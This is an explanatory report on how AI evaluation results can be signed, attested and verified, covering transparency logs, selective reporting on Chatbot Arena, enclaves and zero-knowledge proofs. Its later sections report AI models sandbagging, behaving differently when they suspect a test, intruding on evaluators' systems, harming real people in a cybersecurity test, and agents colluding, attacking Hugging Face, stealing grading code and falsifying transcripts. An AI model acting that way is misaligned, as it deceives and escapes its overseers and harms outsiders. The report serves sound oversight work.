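SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a more general scheme from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the scheme's main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, as a proposed standard from June 2026. Under this scheme, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature,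 adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. An issuer can also register only a hash of its material, so an AI developer could register an evaluation log without revealing the test questions.

The service doesn't check whether the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, and that registering one "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". They also note that issuers may register some statements and withhold others. They list, among SCITT's benefits, a way to confirm that a source has provided a complete history of statements about a component. Because issuers can withhold statements, this can only mean a complete history of the registered ones.

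They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. This would stop a developer from using a good result it hadn't registered, but the developer could still leave bad results unregistered.

### Who signs evaluation logs now

No leading AI developer or government testing institute appears to publish signed evaluation logs yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a cryptographically secure audit trail was one to three years away and rated developers' own unverified results as providing very little confidence.

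The nearest thing to a signed evaluation log is probably an unfinished feature on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a "verified" badge for scores from tests run with Inspect on the site's own computing service, with a cryptographic token to confirm that they ran that way. Evaluation Cards also marks some results as "verified", but its *Get a verified checkmark* explains that these results only have to come from an account linked to the organisation, so a developer could invent a score and still get the checkmark.

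Some smaller projects do sign test results. The open-source tool in insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* can sign a test run and add a SCITT receipt. NVIDIA's *Publishing Recipe Evidence* covers signed test results for computer clusters and warns that a signature attests the recorded result, "not that a specific cluster existed". Yobitel's *Sigstore-verified envelopes (keyless)* describes how the company signed 50 benchmark records with a key made for the purpose, used once and destroyed. Unless someone kept a copy of the key, nobody can use it to sign altered versions of those records.

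### False entries, missing events and fresh logs

Test software can write a false entry before anyone seals the log. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether a model playing a text adventure would report honestly on its quest. In one game the model wrote, "But I do not halt yet," but the software recorded that it had halted and declared the quest complete, with a confidence of 0.75. Readers can find this mistake because the log also contains the model's words, which is a good reason to publish transcripts along with scores.

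Sometimes the transcript is wrong too. Batzner and colleagues reran some public tests and found one where the official record contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In their own run the same model did answer, though it still scored low. They attribute the empty answers to how the model was served in the official test.

A chain also covers only the events that the software records. If logging fails during the chatbot's fortieth answer, the next answer becomes entry 40 and the chain has no visible gap. An auditor with the list of 50 questions would notice that an answer was missing. An open-ended test of an AI agent has no such list, so a missing action could easily go unnoticed, including one that the agent kept out of the log.

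The person who holds the signing key can replace the whole log. If the chatbot gives three dangerous answers, an employee with the key can rewrite them, recompute the 50 hashes in under a second and sign the new chain. Nothing in the file shows that an earlier version existed, so only an outsider who received the hashes during the test could tell. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for signed records of model training, uses a single key managed by the platform, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

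### A genuine clean log from a model that fails

A developer can mislead people with an unaltered signed log by running a test several times and publishing only a clean log. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, independently for each question. The chance that it gives no dangerous answers on a 50-question test is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one clean log is 1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰, or about 0.55.

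The developer then publishes the clean log and says nothing about the other runs. The chatbot really gave all 50 answers, the grader scored them correctly, and the hashes and signature are valid. A typical unpublished log would contain two or three dangerous answers.

The clean log is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many runs the developer made. The last column of the table gives the failure rate above which a clean log would occur less than 5% of the time.

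| Runs made | Chance of at least one clean log if the model fails 5% of the time | Failure rates that a clean log rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | Above 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.33 | Above 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Above 10.0% |
| 20 | 0.80 | Above 11.2% |

If the developer abandons each run at the first dangerous answer and starts again, it needs about 240 questions on average to get a clean log, compared with about 650 if it finishes every run. Inspect writes a log even when a user interrupts a run, so the abandoned attempts stay in the folder until somebody deletes them.

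The search works only because a model's answers can vary between runs. When Bronder repeated one fixed configuration ten times on each of four game setups, the verdicts were unstable on three.

Developers can also choose which test results to report. They often publish results from benchmarks on which a model does well and leave out weaker ones, according to the studies that *GardenBench* (2026) reviews. Readers can seldom compare these scores with anyone else's. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

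### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Selective testing is best documented on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants of a model but published a score only for their preferred one. Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for vision models.

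Luck affects every score, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is right, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. But when a company picks the best of many scores, that score is often high partly because of chance. If 27 identical models had scores this imprecise, the highest would be about 21 points too high on average.

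The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing ten variants gives a gain of about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gives about 50. These figures are hard to reconcile. Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. That seems a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck alone, because Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation with identical models.

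Real variants also differ in quality, and a better model does deserve a higher score. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But readers still don't learn how many variants did worse, or how closely the company fitted the model to these voters' tastes. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address this point. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena did criticise Meta for not making clear that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised for human preference.

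Arena also denies that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and says that any provider can test as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs, which may mean that few people understood the policy. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

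If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. This should help, but if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would remove only about half of the amount by which luck raised the score.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is for the chatbot's developer to register each run in advance by publishing a hash of its plan, including the questions, the grader and the stopping rule. If the developer registers ten runs and publishes the results of only one, everyone can see that nine are missing. Secret practice runs also become less useful, because a new registered run still has only a 7.7% chance of being clean.

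The developer could cheat by running the evaluation ten times first, picking the clean log and then registering the plan as if the run had not happened yet. An outsider can prevent this by drawing the 50 questions from a large pool after registration, so that an old log would contain the wrong questions.

Researchers have tried simpler forms of registration. Bronder saved the rules for one experiment 18 seconds before starting it, and the Inspect log recorded which version of the code had run. Faking that order would require fabricating hours of model output, but the record doesn't rule out an earlier, unreported run. Bronder also discloses drafting another set of rules while the test was already running. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) also discloses that three runs in one set of 13 training runs came before the plan was final.

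*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) goes too far in claiming that its locked plan makes later changes to the criteria "impossible rather than merely discouraged". The plan is stored in a version-control system, whose owner can rewrite the history unless somebody else has a copy.

Counting every run would solve the chatbot problem if the count were complete. Ten runs would contain about 25 dangerous answers in 500, so readers could calculate the 5% failure rate. Numbering the runs would reveal a missing run in one series, but the developer could start a second series on another machine. The checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* includes a record of costs that covers excluded and aborted runs, which an auditor could compare with the computing bills. The comparison might expose a hidden run of an expensive agent test,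 but 50 short questions cost too little to stand out.

Giving the log to an outside party stops the developer from replacing it later, but doesn't guarantee that the public sees every result. Arena, an outside party, had the votes from all the private tests, but its policy was to publish results only for publicly available models. Whoever holds the log therefore also needs a duty to publish. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time.

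An outsider that runs the tests itself has a complete list of its own runs, and *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that independent verifiers run the tests without knowing which model they are scoring. The developer could still test variants in private and submit the one that scored best. But if the outsider tests that variant once, on new questions, and has to publish the result, a variant that scored best only by luck has no advantage.

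## Proving which model and which test produced a score

An outside evaluator that reaches a model through the developer's service cannot tell which model is answering, even if it runs its own tests and publishes every result. The developer could send the evaluator's questions to a more cautious model than the one its customers get. A routing service could also swap in a cheaper model to save money, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out. The evaluator could check which model it was testing if it had the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but many developers keep these secret. Evaluators also keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model on them.

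Two techniques can show which model and which test produced a score without either side revealing confidential information. One relies on special hardware and the other on mathematical proofs.

### How an enclave identifies its software

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company running the server should be unable to read or change its contents.

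When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software loaded into it. To find out what is running, a user sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that should never leave the chip, and the user receives the result, called an attestation. The user then checks that the signature leads back through certificates to the manufacturer's root key and that the measurement matches software the user trusts. The random number must also be the one just sent, because otherwise somebody could be replaying an old attestation.

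The software in the enclave can add other data for the hardware to sign, such as the hash of a model or a test score. The hardware doesn't check this data, so the user also has to know what the software does. If the source code is public, anyone can read it, rebuild the program and see whether they get the same measurement.

### The three steps of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to run safety tests in enclaves when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

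The design starts with an optional step for models too large for the audit enclave. The developer sends the encrypted model to another enclave, which quantises it, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This enclave signs the hashes of both versions, so others can check that the quantised model came from the original.

To start the audit, the developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave. It then publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. According to the paper's text, the attestation covers the result, but the pseudocode leaves the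 result out of the signed data. This looks like a slip, but in a system built from the pseudocode, somebody could replace the score without invalidating the signature.

The last step covers everyday use. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match them. With every answer, the user gets an attestation that includes the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer.

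Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design.

| Goal | What it requires | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the model | Hashes of the weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result comes from an approved version of the test | A hash of the test code and questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test stay secret | Encryption in transit and in memory |
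| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the testing environment | Public enclave software, build scripts and hashes |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session carries over to the next | A fresh enclave with empty memory for each session |
| Output verifiability | Users can confirm that an answer came from the audited model | An attestation with each answer |

The threat model includes two kinds of attacker. A network attacker can intercept, alter or fake messages. An attacker with physical or privileged access to the server can copy its memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

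The design doesn't protect against attackers who block messages. This makes selective reporting possible, because whoever runs the server could cut the connection before the enclave publishes a bad score. The enclave publishes an attestation before it receives the model, so the log might show that an audit started and never finished, but that first attestation doesn't identify the model.

### The prototype and its costs

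The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with its weights quantised to 4 bits each. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the unquantised model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

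| | 4-bit model in an enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices it lists imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, which is $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from running the model without a GPU, which was necessary because Amazon's enclaves did not support GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that have their own enclave features. They had not built that version, and one large model could not yet run across several such GPUs.

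When an audit uses a quantised model in place of the full one, the enclave's attestation can prove that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Accuracy on MMLU was 7.5 points lower in the enclave, though part of that gap came from a different limit on text length. The two models gave 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500, too few to rule out a sizeable difference in their toxicity rates.

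### Checking an AI that scores grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same approach to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but applicants want evidence that the agency used the rubric it had adopted. Bicakci describes a design but reports no prototype or measured costs.

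The agency's software first hashes the submitted file. It then extracts the visible text and strips out hidden material, such as white text on a white background telling the model to give full marks, and records anything suspicious. An enclave loads the model, the rubric and the prompt, scores the cleaned text and signs a bundle containing the output, the hashes and a trusted timestamp. A human panel makes the funding decision. Someone who later receives the bundle can check five things:

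1. The attestation's signature leads back to the hardware maker's root key.
2. The measurement matches a public list of hashes for the approved model, rubric and prompt.
3. The output matches the hash that the enclave signed.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than any dispute.

The cleaning takes place outside the enclave, so the fourth check does not show that the model read the whole proposal. If the cleaning software dropped a page, all five checks would still pass. An auditor could find the error by cleaning the original file again and comparing the hashes. The design allows this but does not include it among the five checks. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to do so.

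Now suppose the model marks down proposals from little-known universities. The enclave would accurately record every unfair score, and the bundles would pass all five checks. As Bicakci writes, attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". A rejected applicant could use the bundle to prove what output the model gave the panel. To show bias, they would need different evidence, such as the scores the model gives to proposals that differ only in the university's name.

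### Proofs that don't need trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing some of its inputs. To use one for a language model, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash. When the model answers a question, the developer's software expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and generates a proof that the committed weights and the question lead to that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

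South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. The developer makes a proof for each test question and publishes them as a bundle. It can keep the individual answers private by making a further proof that reveals only the total score. The researchers demonstrated this on small models, including one that recognised handwritten digits and a language model similar to GPT-2. The language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

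A valid bundle shows that the developer has a model that earns the stated score, but not that customers are using it. Customers can check by asking for a proof of an answer they received and comparing its weights hash with the one in the bundle. Proving every answer before sending it would be slow, so South and colleagues suggest sending answers immediately and proving them later, or only when someone asks.

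Requesting proofs for randomly chosen answers can make cheating risky even if the developer proves only a few. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for 5% of answers, and the committed model would not have given those answers. The chance that 60 random requests include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

For several years, proofs for large models required too much computation and memory. *NanoZK* (2026) reported tests of EZKL, the tool South and colleagues used, on a machine with 64 GB of memory. EZKL could handle a model that represented each token with 512 numbers but ran out of memory beyond that size. Even in September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* reported that proving a GPT-2 Small calculation on just 16 tokens took about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

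### What proofs cost in late 2026

Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that such proofs were still impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two new systems had changed that. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The other system came from MoonMath.ai (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*).

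| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second (4,096 in 92.5 seconds) |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 21 seconds on one processor thread | About 19 seconds on one processor core |
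| Computing time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving a medical chatbot's answers to 2,000 questions of this length would cost about $128 at that price and take one GPU about 51 hours. Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a test of short answers from a mid-sized model. Long agent tests are harder, since Solberg's largest reported proof covered only 16,384 tokens and FlashProve's tests used only 1,024.

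Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but checks less of each answer. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof covers only a single token by default, the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter.

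FlashProve can optionally check every token of a longer answer, but it doesn't verify the random choices between likely words. A shortened answer also passes, so a developer could cut off a chatbot's reply just before it recommended a dangerous dose. Sable proves where the answer ends and derives its random choices from a number that the client helps set. If the auditor supplies a new number for each question, the developer can't keep rerunning a question until it gets a safe answer.

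Both systems produce proofs for a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The proved score belongs to the modified version, so it applies to the model customers use only if the developer offers them that version.

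According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also warns that FlashProve's paper, machine-checked protocol and running code may not match exactly. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that there were no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

Checking only a sample of the values inside the model takes less computation than proving the full run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its calculation, while an older system needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But a sample can miss cheating elsewhere in the calculation, and the server has to reveal the weights used in the sampled part.

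### What readers still have to trust

An enclave's attestation is reliable only if the hardware maker is honest and careful with its keys. Anyone with the maker's root key could certify a fake chip and sign scores for tests that never ran. In the Attestable Audits prototype, the hardware maker is Amazon, which also runs the servers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

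Physical attacks are a more immediate worry. In 2025, security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could bypass the protections of some widely used enclaves, for example by tampering with how the machine addresses its memory. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it offers on its H100 chips, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Physical attacks matter most when a developer runs the audit in its own data centre, because it has both physical access and a reason to want a good score. An independent host would be safer. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem, although they depend on sound cryptography and correct proof-checking software.

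Neither an enclave's signature nor a proof of which code ran corrects a faulty test. If the grading code counts dangerous answers as safe, an enclave will still sign the wrong score, and a developer can still prove that that code produced it. Secrecy makes such errors harder to find, because when only the auditor and the regulator can read the test, everyone else sees just its hash.

The deployed model also has to be the one that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report published by FAR.AI, notes that a developer may modify a model after outsiders evaluate it, which can invalidate their results. Proving which version is running would expose the change. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the hidden instructions, filters and tools around a model, which can change its answers just as much. For this reason, Bicakci's enclave measures the prompt as well as the model, and a chatbot's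 attestation would have to do the same.

Suppose a chatbot scores 98% on a safety test in an enclave, and every check on the attestation succeeds. Unless somebody has compromised the hardware or its keys, the attestation shows that the test with hash T ran on the model with hash M in an enclave with measurement S, and that the result was 98%. Many readers will wrongly conclude that the chatbot has been proved 98% safe.

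## From an authentic evaluation record to a safety claim

A developer wants to release a medical chatbot and offers the signed log of a safety test on which it scored 98%. Assume that nobody has altered the log, that an attestation ties it to the right model and that the developer is not hiding any other runs. To get from this log to the claim that the chatbot is safe to release, five more things have to be true:

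1. The grader scored the answers correctly.
2. The test measures medical safety.
3. The testers got the chatbot to show its full ability.
4. The chatbot behaved as it would have outside a test.
5. The result carries over to the people who will use it.

Suppose each of these five has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the log itself had only a 95% chance of being authentic, the total would be 56%, so perfect sealing adds three percentage points. Raising any one of the five from 90% to 99% would add about six. The example shows why a better seal soon adds little, although the real steps are not independent and developers rarely know the probabilities.

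### Scoring the answers

Say the test had 2,000 questions and the grader flagged 40 answers as dangerous. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers and never flags a safe one, the chatbot actually gave 80 dangerous answers, so its score should be 96%.

The same error can do more damage if the developer later installs the grader as a filter. It will block the 40 dangerous answers it can recognise and let the other 40 through. If the developer then repeated the test with the same grader, the score would be 100%, although 2% of the questions still led to a dangerous answer.

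People can also mistake a working grader for a broken one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, and the grader flagged some runs that looked honest. peralice at first relied on the model's account of its work and thought the grader had bugs, but then found that the numbers in the model's code differed slightly from the ones it claimed to use, and that the difference mattered. Only the code showed this, so a log that kept just the model's final explanation would have supported the wrong verdict.

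### Measuring the right thing

A chatbot that answers every question with "ask your doctor" would probably score 100% on this test. Every grade would be correct, but the test would have measured caution, and a user having an allergic reaction may need a real answer. The test lacks what psychologists call construct validity. A test has construct validity to the extent that its score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

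In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues checked 445 language-model benchmarks for practices that support construct validity. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the benchmarks that met the selection criteria.

| Practice | Share of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
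| Compare the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Pick at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. Even among the benchmarks with a definition, almost half defined a contested concept. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example, which is close to what the chatbot's developer wants to claim.

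The way testers choose questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. For the chatbot, 40 dangerous answers in 2,000 would imply a true rate between about 1.5% and 2.7% only if the questions were a random sample of what users ask.

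These percentages are rough. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers published benchmarks, and only 8.1% of them were about alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), so developers' private safety tests may be better or worse. But a developer that relies on a published benchmark can't assume anyone has validated it.

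### Full ability and cheating

The developer might also argue that the chatbot cannot help anyone make a poison, because it failed a test of the necessary knowledge. But a model that has the knowledge could still fail because of a poor prompt, a broken tool, too little time or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered sandbagging in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding is a year old and depends on how well testers can detect sandbagging. Also in December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that tested ten methods for detecting it.

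Transcripts help identify the more ordinary causes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI case study, describes how reading them guards against problems that would undermine claims about what a model can do. If a model scores zero because a tool broke, the score alone looks like inability, but the transcript will usually contain the tool's error messages.

Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. AISI mistakenly made one cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. AISI counts such attempts with an automated monitor and treats the counts as minimums, since the monitor may miss some. If a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, an intact log will record a pass for an ability the model may not have.

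### A model that suspects a test

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The same evaluation log can support a strong or a weak safety claim, depending on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 500 test runs, and in 480 of them it mentions that it may be in a test. If the suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the 500 clean runs rule out a misbehaviour rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the suspicion always makes it behave well, the evidence comes from the other 20 runs, which rule out only rates above 14% at the same confidence level.

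None of this proves deception, since a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, just as an employee may serve a suspected mystery shopper like any other customer. The suspicion may not even show that the model can recognise tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models still put the chance of being in an evaluation at 15% to 55% when their instructions said they were serving real users. AISI's 96% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often Mythos 5.2 has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that rate is also near 96%, the test resembles real use in this respect.

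Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that a broad range of models judged scenarios about starting a war differently, and relied on different information, when one sentence beforehand told them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same even when they remarked that they were in a test.

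How much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is in a benchmark may depend on the model. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

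Anthropic found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which doesn't require any effect on the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader needs both to correct the score.

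*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences. AISI had to consider this explanation after an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, an earlier model called Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that these people were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

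One recommendation is to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, since the people in the incident described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) were real. So a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. The article reports that newer models did better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains it.

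A transcript in which the model never mentions being tested doesn't show that it suspected nothing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in AISI's December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also suspect a test without writing that down.

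*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### From test questions to real users

Even a valid test with a correct grader can give the wrong figure for real use if users ask a different mix of questions. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's test questions are general and 10% are about doses, and it gives dangerous answers to 1% of the general questions and 11% of the dose questions. The overall rate of dangerous answers is 2%, which gives the score of 98%. If 40% of real users' questions are about doses and the rest are general, the rate in use will be 5%, although the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question.

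The format of a test matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often carried out an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Those answers would have earned credit on a test of questions about right and wrong. The medical chatbot might similarly give the correct maximum dose of a medicine when asked and still exceed it when filling in a prescription form.

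Testers can cover only a limited number of scenarios, and AISI lists this among the limits on its results, along with models' awareness of being evaluated. It has also tried to make its tests more realistic. In one study, AISI took summaries of tasks that its staff had given to a coding agent and ran them in its test environment, to find out whether the tasks or the environment made models suspicious.

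### Agents that changed the test

The discussion so far has assumed that the model under test cannot alter the test. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI altered a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

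On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

A signature added after the settings changed would have protected an accurate record of a test that nobody at OpenAI had approved. An auditor could catch the change by comparing the log with a hash of the approved settings, as long as the agents couldn't reach that hash. The retrieval of the grading code is harder to deal with, because reading a file doesn't have to change anything in the test or its log. An agent that has read the code can tailor its answers to the grader, and all the hashes will still match.

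The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But signing each transcript as it was written would have preserved the false entries, because they were there from the start.

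### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

Unlike a final score, these records let them work out who had done what and in which order, and show that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

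The investigators also tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many of those transcripts were missing some activity. This check is useful for any auditor because it compares records from two different systems.

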